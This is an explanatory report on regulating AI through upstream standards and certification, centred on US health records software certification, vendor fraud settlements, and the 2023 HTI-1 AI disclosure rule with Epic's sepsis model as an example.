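# Data infrastructure standards as a point of leverage for governing AI

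## What upstream standards are and how they could influence AI

Data infrastructure standards are published specifications for how computer systems record, label, store and exchange data. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems depend on these standards, as well as on chips, data centres and the online platforms through which people use AI. A government that wants to change how companies build or use AI can therefore regulate something AI needs instead of regulating AI directly. The US health department tried this in 2023, when it added AI disclosure duties to its certification programme for medical records software, but it repealed them in October 2026. Governments have adopted or considered comparable rules for European health data, chips, cloud computing, training data, media labels and digital platforms.

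### Basic terms

A standard is a consensus document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, according to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) definition given by HL7 UK, the British affiliate of the main health data standards body. For example, a sheet of A4 paper fits any A4 printer, whoever made either, but no one has to make A4 paper. The World Trade Organization's treaty on technical barriers to trade defines a "standard" as a specification with which compliance is voluntary and a "technical regulation" as a mandatory one. People often confuse the two terms, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022). No one has to follow a standard for health records or for labelling AI-made images until a law, a contract or a payment rule requires it. Companies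 can usually influence the text well before then. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, describes a voluntary code under which standards bodies allow 60 days for comments from interested parties in other countries.

An application programming interface (API) is a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. A weather app, for example, uses one to fetch forecasts from the forecaster's computers. Certification is a formal finding by a regulator or approved body that a product meets listed criteria, as indicated by the approval mark on a motorcycle helmet. ISO's *Conformity assessment* page distinguishes certification from testing, which only determines a product's characteristics. A laboratory measures how much force the helmet absorbs, and the certifier gives written assurance that it meets the requirement.

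"Upstream" here refers to the inputs and systems that AI depends on, and "downstream" refers to the AI products built on them and how those products are used. For example, a flour mill is upstream of a loaf of bread. Many governments require millers to add iron or folic acid to flour. This changes the bread at thousands of bakeries, and no one has to inspect each bakery to enforce it. Leverage is the ability to change what happens downstream by setting rules upstream. A chokepoint is a point in a supply chain that most users must pass through and few parties control.

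### Why a regulator might act upstream

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes infrastructure as a "gatekeeping layer" that determines what developers can build, who can build it and under what conditions they can deploy it. That is plausible for chips, energy, data and cloud services taken together, but a rule about any one of them would not necessarily give a government much control. The practical reasons for acting upstream are more modest.

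One reason to govern AI upstream is that there are fewer firms to supervise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a set of proposals for governing the most capable models, notes that only a few companies can carry out the training runs (the computations) that produce such models. The businesses and people who use these models are too numerous for any agency to supervise one by one.

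Governments also already have legal powers over many inputs. An agency that licenses chip exports or certifies medical software can often add a condition to the licence or certificate sooner than a legislature can pass an AI statute. But the condition can't go beyond what the original statute allows, and a later head of the agency can usually withdraw it.

Acting upstream can also let lawmakers avoid defining AI or measuring what it can do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that policy proposals often focus on compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, because it is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", unlike training data or a model's abilities. Officials can find and count chips, and sellers can refuse to deliver them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that developers often learn what a model can do only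 after they have trained or even released it. It proposes a compute threshold, with extra scrutiny only for training runs above it. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* criticises existing policy instruments for assuming, without demonstrating, that hardware controls are technically feasible. A definition of AI also becomes necessary once a regulator wants something specific to AI, such as a statement of what data a vendor trained its product on, because someone then has to decide which software counts.

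### Four things an upstream rule can do

Some upstream rules deny an input to certain users, as export controls on AI chips do. Others let users have the input only if they meet a requirement. Under the scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only developers who submit to oversight would be authorised to train potentially risky frontier systems. Conditions let users gain access by complying, but a condition that nobody can meet amounts to denial.

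A rule can also require disclosure. The same proposals list requirements for AI companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, inform it about their physical and cyber security, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. None of these requirements stops anything directly, so their effect depends on someone reading the information and having the power or money to act on it.

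The remaining function is to open access by requiring whoever holds an input to share it with rivals or newcomers. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes an example from banking. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, runs the messaging system that banks use to send one another payment instructions. It refused to admit the French post office, La Poste, arguing that it was not a traditional bank. In 1997 the European Commission found that SWIFT held a monopolistic position and had to follow an open-access model. More institutions then joined and came to depend on SWIFT.

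An access rule can increase the use of the thing it regulates. If a government requires hospitals' software suppliers or online platforms to release data through an API, AI developers may get data they could not get before, which may lead to more AI. A regulator may want that result to promote competition or better products, but it is a mistake to count such a rule as a restraint on AI. The SWIFT case also shows how access can increase leverage later, since each bank that joined was one more that a government could threaten to cut off.

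### Gatekeepers, hubs and intermediaries

Legal scholars developed much of this reasoning to address corporate fraud, long before anyone applied it to AI. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as a dishonest company's accountants and lawyers. Kraakman defined gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For example, an accountant can hold up a share sale by refusing to sign. Kraakman's later survey, *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998), identifies the main weakness of this approach. When the misconduct is intentional, success depends largely on how easily wrongdoers can "contract around" honest gatekeepers, and one accountant's refusal achieves little if the company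 can hire a more obliging one.

Some firms police others without any law telling them to. For example, a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell notes that banks watch borrowers for illegal activity that might reduce the value of their collateral. Courts and legislators have often assumed that online platforms have similar reasons to do so. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, think this was a mistake because many harms fall on people outside the platform's network, many bad actors cannot pay damages, and platforms earn money from user engagement even when it is harmful. Automated monitoring has also made prevention more feasible. They conclude that economics does not support broadly shielding platforms from liability.

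Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, is warier. Gatekeepers depend financially on the clients they are supposed to watch, and may try harder to escape liability than to prevent wrongdoing. Where several work on one transaction, their responsibilities can leave gaps. Supporters must also show that gatekeeper liability improves on punishing wrongdoers alone, at reasonable cost, and Tuch doubts that sceptical policymakers will ever find the proof sufficient. Tuch nevertheless backs a scheme, modelled on money-laundering rules, in which gatekeepers report their suspicions to a regulator and receive immunity in return. The scope of the immunity is hard to set. Narrow immunity makes reporting another burden added to gatekeepers' existing duties, while broad immunity gives a gatekeeper that has filed its report less reason to keep looking. A duty on cloud companies to report suspicious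 AI customers would raise the same problem.

Farrell and Newman argue that networks of finance and information tend to concentrate most of their traffic in a few hubs, because newcomers prefer to connect to points that already have many connections. SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. A state with authority over a hub can collect the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, the state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions capable of using it. The United States and its allies, when they agreed, could do both through SWIFT. On the internet, the United States could require companies at the hubs to hand over information, but it lacked the institutions to make them cut off other states.

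Farrell and Newman's account of chokepoints excludes markets with many suppliers and no need for network infrastructure. A published data format that anyone may implement is not a chokepoint by itself, however widely people use it, because it has no owner who can withhold it. But a government can create a chokepoint by requiring a certificate of conformity before a product can be sold, or before a buyer can receive public money for using it.

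That step brings in certifiers, auditors and other intermediaries. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) treats regulation as a relationship among three parties (regulator, intermediary and target), while earlier accounts usually included two. Regulators use intermediaries because they lack people and access in the field, expertise, independence or legitimacy. The arrangement can fail if the target comes to dominate the intermediary, and the risk grows when targets pay for their own audits and can choose their auditor. Accredited private auditors certified a Karachi factory shortly before it burned down in 2012. Inspection firms also tend to prefer desk audits to field visits because they cost less, and they press regulators for rules that they can check from documents.

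Researchers have already proposed using cloud providers as intermediaries in governing AI. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of how governments might regulate AI systems in use, describes Egan and Heim's proposal that the United States require cloud providers to verify the identity of their advanced AI customers, much as banks must verify theirs under anti-money-laundering law. Heim and colleagues go further, proposing that providers act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

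### Five questions for any upstream rule

These theories suggest five questions about a rule: what it covers, what the penalty is for breaking it, how well it fits, how people can check compliance, and how durable it is.

Coverage means how much downstream AI passes through the regulated point and how easy that point is to avoid. Kraakman describes the same problem with accountants, whose clients can switch to a more obliging one. *Beyond Training* reports Alexander's argument that capable open-weight models have made control through compute partly obsolete, because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines instead of relying on a handful of cloud providers. The argument is stronger for using AI than for training the largest models, which still takes equipment that few companies have.

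The sanction is what the upstream firm loses by disobeying. A vendor has much more to fear from losing a certificate that hospitals require before they buy than from a warning letter. The firm will also consider how likely the regulator is to impose the penalty, and weigh the expected loss against the customers it would lose by obeying. Tuch's concern about gatekeepers who depend on their clients for income applies here.

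An upstream rule is a good fit if it affects the behaviour the regulator cares about. A rule on flour can put folic acid in bread, but it can't limit the salt that bakers add. Thresholds based on training compute have a similar gap. A small model that ranks patients for intensive care beds may do more damage than a very large one that drafts the hospital's letters, but a compute threshold would single out only the large one.

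Inspectors need to tell real compliance from paperwork. Officials can count chips in a warehouse, but an inspector reading a written disclosure about training data may see that the vendor has filled in every field without knowing whether the contents are true. The preference for desk audits makes this worse, because if auditors can check a rule cheaply from documents, a firm can also satisfy it with documents.

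A rule is durable if it is hard for new officials to repeal, for developers to avoid by doing without the regulated input, and for companies to escape by moving their work abroad. Farrell and Newman argue that network hubs are hard to displace in the short to medium term. States disadvantaged by a hub still look for alternatives, however. When Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, Germany tried to develop wireless communication instead.

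How much each question matters depends on what the rule does. A ban on chip sales fails if buyers can find another seller, even if the records are good. A disclosure duty can still work if some vendors avoid it, but it achieves nothing if the disclosures are false and no one relies on them. Wide coverage under an access duty probably leads to more AI, which is a success only if the regulator wanted more.

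### A worked example

Suppose, and all these figures are invented, that hospitals are considering 100 AI tools, with one purchase decision for each. A rule requires certified vendors to publish certain facts about how they trained and tested their tools. Certified vendors supply 60 of the 100. Of those 60 tools, 30 have complete disclosures. Buyers read 10 of those 30 disclosures before purchase. The published facts can then affect at most 10 of the 100 decisions:

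100 × 60% × 50% × 33.3% = 10

Because the proportions multiply, a rule that does fairly well at each stage can still reach only a small share of decisions. To show where extra effort would help, the last column of the table gives the number of decisions the rule would reach if the regulator perfected one stage and the other two proportions stayed the same.

| Stage | Tools remaining | Decisions within reach if this stage alone were perfect |
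|---|---|---|
| A certified vendor supplies the tool | 60 | about 17 |
| The disclosure is complete | 30 | 20 |
| The buyer reads it before purchase | 10 | 30 |

With these numbers, extending certification to every vendor in the country would do less than persuading hospitals to read what vendors already publish. The rule could change at most 10 purchases out of 100, because a buyer may read a disclosure and buy the tool anyway. If reading changes one purchase in five, the rule changes two.

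The calculation leaves out one way the rule could have a larger effect. A vendor that expects to publish poor test results may improve or drop the tool before any buyer sees the disclosure. This could happen with any of the 60 tools from certified vendors, but a vendor has little reason to do either if it can leave the unfavorable fields blank and keep its certificate.

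## How certification spread through American health records software

In the invented example, certified vendors supplied 60 of every 100 AI tools. In American health records software, the certified share is close to 100. In 2008, few US hospitals had an electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians keep patient records. By 2024, almost all had one with a government-backed certificate. No federal law requires software companies to obtain that certificate, but Congress paid hospitals and doctors to use certified products, and from 2015 those who did not take part lost some of their federal payments.

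### Paying for certified software

Doctors had been slow to buy this software with their own money. *Influence of HITECH Subsidy Payments on the Rate of Adoption* (Ford, Mennemeyer and colleagues, 2014) lists the reasons as the cost of installing and maintaining it, disruption to doctors' work, lost productivity during the changeover, and worries about data security.

In February 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act as part of that year's economic stimulus package. The Act authorised tens of billions of dollars in subsidies for hospitals and eligible physicians that adopted certified electronic health record systems, according to *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program*, a study of investment in health software. The money came through Medicare, which is public insurance mainly for people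 over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

Hospitals and doctors had to use certified software and show "meaningful use" of it, which meant meeting set targets for recording and reporting clinical information. In the first stage, clinicians had to meet 15 core objectives. A second stage required more of the software and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care.

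Payments began in 2011. From 2015, clinicians who did not take part in the scheme were reimbursed less for treating patients. Hospitals in the Medicare part of the scheme also faced penalties from that year, according to AJMC's *EHR Adoption in US Hospitals Progresses but Challenges Persist*, and small and rural hospitals, which lagged in adoption, were the most exposed to them. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* (2026) puts the total subsidy at $21.8 billion for hospitals and $16.2 billion for office-based providers, with 98% of hospitals and 60% of eligible office-based providers taking part.

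None of this legally required vendors to certify their products, and the latest rule from ONC, the federal office in charge of certification, still calls the programme voluntary (*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, 2026). But a hospital that chose an uncertified EHR gave up its subsidy and, after 2015, some of its Medicare income, so a vendor that declined certification would lose most of its hospital customers.

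### How a product gets its certificate

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, writes the certification requirements but does not test or certify anything itself (ONC, 2024). Each requirement, or "criterion", is something the software must be able to do, such as export a summary of a patient's record. ONC proposes criteria, takes public comments and issues a final rule. It also works with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, on test procedures, software tools and test data.

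The vendor then takes its product to a testing laboratory accredited by a NIST programme and authorised by ONC. If the product passes, the vendor applies to a separate kind of body, an ONC-authorised certification body, which reviews the results and decides whether to issue a certificate. Certified products go on a public register, the Certified Health IT Product List, which also generates an identification number for the product or combination of products a hospital uses. Hospitals enter that number when they report to the payment programme, which links their payments to certification.

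ONC had to move quickly to ensure that certified products would exist when payments started in 2011, so it first ran a temporary scheme. The permanent one became fully operational on 4 October 2012. Under the temporary scheme, one organisation did both the testing and the certifying. The permanent scheme separated these jobs, but according to ONC's *Certification Bodies & Testing Laboratories*, a single organisation can still do both if it keeps a firewall between the two groups. SLI Compliance's *ONC ACB Certification Program Manual* (2025) describes one such company, which software developers engage directly for both services. Abbott and colleagues warned about this kind of arrangement, in which the firm under inspection picks its inspector. ONC limits the risk by requiring outside accreditation and by authorising laboratories and certification bodies for only three years at a time.

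Vendors also choose which criteria to certify against, though in practice the payment programmes largely determine that choice. According to ONC's *Certification Process*, several outside programmes use ONC's "Base EHR Definition" as their list of what certified technology must do. A criterion on that list is therefore close to compulsory for a vendor that sells to hospitals, but a vendor can skip one that no payment programme mentions and its customers don't want.

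Certification bodies must keep checking products after certifying them, both at random and in response to complaints. If a product falls short, the vendor must agree on a plan to correct it. A vendor that fails to carry out the plan can lose the certificate, and ONC's rules then prohibit certification of any of its products until it shows it has fixed the problem. Since 2016 ONC has also been able to review products itself, for example when it has reason to believe a product seriously endangers public health or safety. However, ONC acknowledged in its 2024 overview that certification bodies had not checked every certified product, and it asked users to report problems.

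### How many hospitals and doctors use certified software

In 2024, more than 99% of non-federal acute care hospitals and 91% of office-based physicians had a certified EHR, according to ONC's *National Trends in Hospital and Physician Adoption of Electronic Health Records* (2026). The office's figures for selected years, starting before the HITECH Act, are as follows.

| Year | Hospitals with an EHR | Office-based physicians with an EHR |
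|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 9% | 17% |
| 2010 | 16% | 28% |
| 2012 | 44% | 40% |
| 2014 | 76% | 51% |
| 2016 | 88% | 77% |
| 2020 | 99% | 82% |
| 2024 | 99% | 91% |

People often cite older figures for 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians, from ONC's earlier *National Trends* page. The speed of the rise depends on the definition of an EHR. Up to 2013, the *National Trends* page counted hospitals with a "basic" EHR, one that performed a list of functions such as storing doctors' notes and showing X-ray results. From 2014 it counted hospitals with a certified EHR, and the hospital figure jumped from 59% to 97% in one year. Most of that jump probably reflects the new definition, since the newer series has only 76% of hospitals with an EHR in 2014.

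Hospitals can also own certified software without using all of it. ONC's earlier page reports that 96% of hospitals had certified software in 2019. *Pre-pandemic assessment*, an analysis of that year's survey of hospitals, found that 95% of hospitals with at least 400 beds had a basic EHR, against 73% of those with fewer than 100 beds. Only half of the small hospitals had a "comprehensive" system. A rule attached to the certificate would reach nearly all these hospitals, but not necessarily the work their staff still did in other ways.

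### Whether the payments caused the rise

Hospitals were already buying EHRs before 2009 and might have kept buying them without federal help. Adler-Milstein and Jha (2017) tested this by comparing 4,268 hospitals that were eligible for payments under the law with 851 that were not. They measured how fast adoption grew in each group before and after the payments began, using data from 2008 to 2015. The change among ineligible hospitals served as an estimate of how much growth would have sped up without the payments. The table gives the average yearly increase in the share of hospitals with an EHR, in percentage points.

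| Group | Before the payments | After the payments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives the effect of the law, which the study reports as 7.9 points a year (the rounded figures in the table give 7.8). That adds up to about 40 points over the five years after the payments began. Eligible hospitals gained roughly 71 points in the same period, so by this estimate the law produced a little over half of the increase.

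The comparison has several weaknesses. The payments went to acute care hospitals, so the ineligible group was made up of other kinds of hospital, with different patients and probably different software needs. Before the law, adoption was also rising slowly in one group and hardly at all in the other. If acute care hospitals were about to speed up for other reasons, the method would wrongly credit the law. The method could also understate the effect, because subsidised demand may have given vendors better products and more trained staff, which would have helped ineligible hospitals too. Still, growth in adoption among eligible hospitals more than quadrupled once the payments began, and it is hard to think of another cause that would explain most of the gap between the groups.

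A bigger limit for the question of leverage is that the study cannot separate the effects of the subsidies, the penalties (which began in its last year) and the certificate, because hospitals got them as one package. The certificate determined which products hospitals could buy with the money, but they might have bought just as many EHRs if Congress had paid for any product. The study also leaves out office-based physicians, who adopted EHRs more slowly from 2012 on and took up the subsidies less often.

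It is unclear whether the money was well spent. In the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein said this was hard to say, but predicted that the spending would look worthwhile a decade later. *Association of Electronic Health Record Use Above Meaningful Use Thresholds* reviews earlier research and finds fairly good evidence that electronic health records make care safer, contradictory results on patient satisfaction, and no effect on spending per patient from meeting the meaningful-use targets. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals* reports that some critics called the scheme a "check the box" programme because it rewarded steps such as adopting secure email and counting the messages.

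### eClinicalWorks and the 16 drug codes

In 2017 one of the largest vendors of electronic health records software, eClinicalWorks of Massachusetts, and several of its employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle claims that the company had falsely obtained certification for its product. No court found the company liable.

One criterion required the software to handle standardised drug codes, which let different computer systems refer to the same medicine in the same way. The software was supposed to retrieve any code from a complete database. According to the Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $155 Million*, the company instead typed the 16 codes used in the certification test directly into the software. The software would therefore pass the test but could fail on any other drug.

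The government also alleged that the software's audit log did not accurately record users' actions, and that in some situations the software did not reliably record orders for scans or check for dangerous drug interactions. It said the software failed a requirement to let doctors move their patients' data to another vendor's system. It separately alleged that the company paid kickbacks to customers who promoted its product.

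The test was easy to cheat because vendors could know its contents in advance. ONC publishes draft test methods for comment, including the test data, so that honest vendors can prepare. A laboratory that picked drug codes at random on the day would probably have caught this trick. The complaint alleged that the company had concealed the problems from the certifying body, and did not accuse that body of ignoring them. A more independent certifier using the same test might therefore have missed them too.

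The case began with a user, Brendan Delaney, a software technician who had worked for a New York City health agency. He sued on the government's behalf in 2015, and the Justice Department then took over the case. Delaney received about $30 million of the settlement.

The company and three of its founders were jointly liable for nearly all the money, while a developer paid $50,000 and two project managers paid $15,000 each. The company signed a five-year agreement with the health department's inspector general, which put it under much closer supervision than certification had. It had to hire an outside organisation to assess its software quality controls and report twice a year. It also had to tell customers promptly about safety problems, give them updated software free, and transfer their data to a competitor without charge if they asked.

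### Practice Fusion and the paid opioid alert

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco vendor, agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million in a case that involved a similar false certificate and the advice its software gave to doctors.

Many EHRs include clinical decision support, which shows doctors alerts or suggestions during a visit. Practice Fusion admitted that it had asked a major opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. The Justice Department's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* also describes allegations, which Practice Fusion did not admit, about 13 more sponsored alerts. Drug companies allegedly helped choose the medical guidelines behind the alerts and which patients would trigger them, and in some cases wrote the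 text. The department said that some of the alerts did not reflect accepted medical standards and that doctors wrote numerous prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019.

The department separately alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained its certificate by deception. The criteria required software to let users export a standard set of summaries for all their patients. The company allegedly told its certifying body that the product could do this when several versions could not. After certification, it allegedly disabled the feature altogether, so doctors who wanted their patients' data had to ask the company for it.

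A better test, or a second check a few months later, could have revealed the missing export feature, but not the problem with the opioid alert, which worked as its designers intended. A test can show that software displays an alert when a patient meets certain conditions, but someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether those conditions are sensible, and someone has to ask who paid for the alert. The settlement therefore required an outside oversight organisation to approve any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it, and the company to publish documents about its conduct.

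### Why the penalty came from the False Claims Act

ONC's own sanctions mostly concern the certificate. It can require corrections, suspend or terminate a certificate, or ban a vendor from certification. Its 2024 overview mentions fines only for "information blocking", the separate offence of obstructing the exchange of health data. Withdrawing a certificate also hurts doctors and hospitals that bought the product in good faith, because they may have to replace it to keep their payments. Regulators therefore have good reason to hesitate before withdrawing certification from a product that thousands of doctors use.

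The government could also act against vendors under the False Claims Act, which makes it illegal to claim federal money on false grounds or to cause someone else to do so. In the government's account, a vendor deceived its certifier, and its product was listed as certified. A doctor then bought the product, told Medicare, perhaps in good faith, that the practice met the conditions for payment, and was paid. The doctor's claim was false because the software did not meet the criteria, and the vendor had caused it. The Justice Department used this reasoning against Practice Fusion for Medicare payments covering 2014 to 2016 and Medicaid payments covering 2014 to 2017. It also treated claims that resulted from the paid alerts as false, because kickbacks had tainted them. The department brought the criminal part of the case under the law against kickbacks and called it the first criminal action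 against an EHR vendor.

The Act also lets the government recover up to three times its loss, and it gives private people who bring a case a share of the proceeds, so users and employees have a strong reason to report what inspectors miss. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ Announces Novel FCA Settlement with Leading Electronic Health Record Provider eClinicalWorks* (2017) describes the first settlement as a sign that the Justice Department wanted closer scrutiny of EHR software generally. Crowell & Moring's *Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* places the second in a series of such cases against vendors.

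But the False Claims Act works slowly, and it depends on federal spending. The Practice Fusion settlement came about six years after the first payments in dispute. If Congress had created the same certificate without tying payments to it, a vendor that cheated would have caused no false claim, and the Act would not have applied.

### Two agencies behind one certificate

ONC decides what a certified product must do, but another part of the health department, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), runs the payment programme that gives hospitals a reason to use one. ONC's criteria would lose most of their influence if CMS stopped requiring certified software. CMS has kept the requirement since 2011, under presidents of both parties and even after the original subsidies ended.

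ONC can change the criteria much more easily. It has tightened some checks since the period these cases cover. A 2020 rule, for instance, required vendors to test each year how their products exchange data in the settings where they sell them, and to publish the results, although the vendors run these tests themselves. But in October 2026 ONC removed 14 of the programme's 60 criteria and revised seven more (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). ONC argues that a smaller programme will let more vendors in and give hospitals more choice.

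ONC could therefore add a requirement to the certificate, as it did in 2023 with AI disclosure, and reach nearly every hospital's main records system without new legislation or funding. Checking whether vendors complied would be harder, because ONC still relied on tests that vendors could prepare for and on users to notice problems.

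## The AI disclosure rule for health records software and its repeal

ONC added AI to its certificate when hospitals were relying on prediction software that they had little ability to evaluate. The best-known example came from Epic Systems, the largest American EHR vendor. In 2018 Epic released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. The software calculates a new score from the patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

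### How well the sepsis alert worked

In 2021 a team led by Andrew Wong at the University of Michigan published an independent test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The team compared the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients with whether the patients developed sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the alert threshold the team examined, the model caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays in total, about seven in eight of which were for patients without sepsis.

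Epic's own tests at three sites had given an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 from three outside studies covering more than 900,000 patients or stays. Results also varied widely between hospitals, from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

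Most hospitals that use predictive models get them from their EHR vendor, so the vendor's account of a model matters. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of American hospitals and found that 65% used such models. Of those hospitals, 79% had models from their EHR vendor, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had tested them for bias. ONC later reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023.

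Hospitals that did not test their decision software mostly had to trust the vendor. The California Department of Justice (2026) began asking hospitals about this software in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that vendors treated important information about their models as proprietary.

### What the 2023 rule required

ONC issued its rule, known as HTI-1, in December 2023. Epic, Amazon and Google had opposed the draft, according to Becker's Hospital Review. The rule took effect in February 2024, and its AI requirements applied from 1 January 2025 (ONC 2023).

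The duties applied to a "predictive decision support intervention". ONC defined this as technology that supports decisions using algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data and then produce a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. Epic's first sepsis model, a fairly simple statistical formula fitted to past patients, met the definition as clearly as a large neural network would. An alert that doctors had written themselves, such as "warn if the patient is allergic to this drug", did not meet it and had its own, shorter list of disclosures.

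Vendors had to give their customers 31 facts, which ONC called source attributes, about each predictive tool they supplied. Many people called the result an AI model card or a nutrition label. The table groups the attributes by kind and gives the sort of entry a sepsis alert would need.

| Kind of fact | Number | What the card for a sepsis alert would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | 4 | Who developed the tool and who paid for it; that it gives a risk score, which is a prediction |
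| Purpose | 4 | The intended use, patients and staff, and whether the score informs a clinician's decision or replaces it |
| Cautions | 2 | Patients or wards for which staff should not use it; known risks and limits |
| Development data | 4 | Which patients the training data included and left out; whether the tool uses facts such as race or housing; how closely the training patients resemble the hospital's |
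| Fairness in development | 2 | How the developer tried to make the scores fair and reduce bias |
| External validation | 4 | Who tested the tool on outside data, where, on which patients and how |
| Performance | 5 | Accuracy and fairness on the developer's data and on outside data; studies of whether the tool helps patients |
| Monitoring | 4 | How often someone checks accuracy and fairness after installation, and the results on local data |
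| Updates | 2 | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects problems |

Vendors had to describe these facts in plain language and make them available through the software, on screen or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). ONC let vendors choose the card's form, and they could comply without giving the model to anyone outside the company, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *First Into the Breach*. They could also state that they had no information on some items, including external validation, so a vendor that had never tested its sepsis alert at another hospital could comply by saying so.

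The rule also required vendors to analyse the risks of each tool, take steps to reduce them and set policies for who was responsible. The analysis had to consider validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Vendors had to put a summary of this work on a public web page, whereas only users of the software were entitled to see the 31 facts. Vendors had to keep both the summary and the facts up to date.

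Vendors that sold to hospitals could not easily skip any of this, because ONC put the new criterion in its Base EHR definition.

### What a model card could tell a hospital

Epic's sepsis software is a good guide to how much the cards could have achieved. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals could adjust using data from their own past patients before switching it on. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The second version outperformed the first at every site, but its results still differed a lot between sites. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers chose the alert threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

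| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Epic told the researchers that its internal tests had given an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86. A card with those numbers would have been accurate and would have given a buyer a fair idea of how well the model ranks patients, but not of where to set the alert threshold. A hospital in Georgia that copied Michigan's threshold of 14 would have flagged far more patients than it needed to.

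Nor does a good AUC guarantee that most alerts are right. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but only one in five of the patients flagged there had sepsis. The share of correct alerts depends on how common the disease is as well as on the model:

correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis whom the model correctly does not flag, was 96% at MetroHealth. In 1,000 stays there, about 18 patients would have sepsis, and the model would flag about 11 of them, along with about 39 of the 982 patients without sepsis. About 11 of the 50 alerts, or 22%, would be correct, close to the 20% that the researchers measured (the difference comes from rounding). A vendor can't calculate this percentage for a hospital without knowing how common sepsis is there.

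Wong and colleagues conclude that each hospital should test the model on its own patients. All four sites had also adjusted the model to local data, so none was running quite the version that Epic had tested. A vendor's card can't replace that local test, but it is a useful starting point because it shows a hospital what the developer expects and what the developer has never tried.

A card could also have left out one of the main suspected flaws in the first version of the model, its use of antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the score could rise after the doctor had noticed the problem. HTI-1 required vendors to disclose whether a tool used certain demographic, social and health-status data, but not to list every input. A careful vendor might have mentioned the antibiotic orders under known limitations, but vendors could complete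 the card without doing so.

Disclosure may also have little effect on tools hospitals have already installed. In August 2025, eight months after the duties began, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using Epic's second version, but more than 100 were still using the first, years after independent studies had criticised it. Some may have had good reasons to keep it, such as the cost of retraining staff. But hospitals could already read about its faults in medical journals, so a card repeating them would probably not have persuaded many more to switch.

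### The tools the rule left out

The rule applied to tools that the certified vendor supplied but, as the Bipartisan Policy Center points out, generally not to tools from other companies. If a hospital bought a sepsis alert from a start-up and connected it to its EHR, the EHR vendor had to provide a place to record information about the alert, but no one had to supply that information, and the start-up could refuse if the hospital asked for it.

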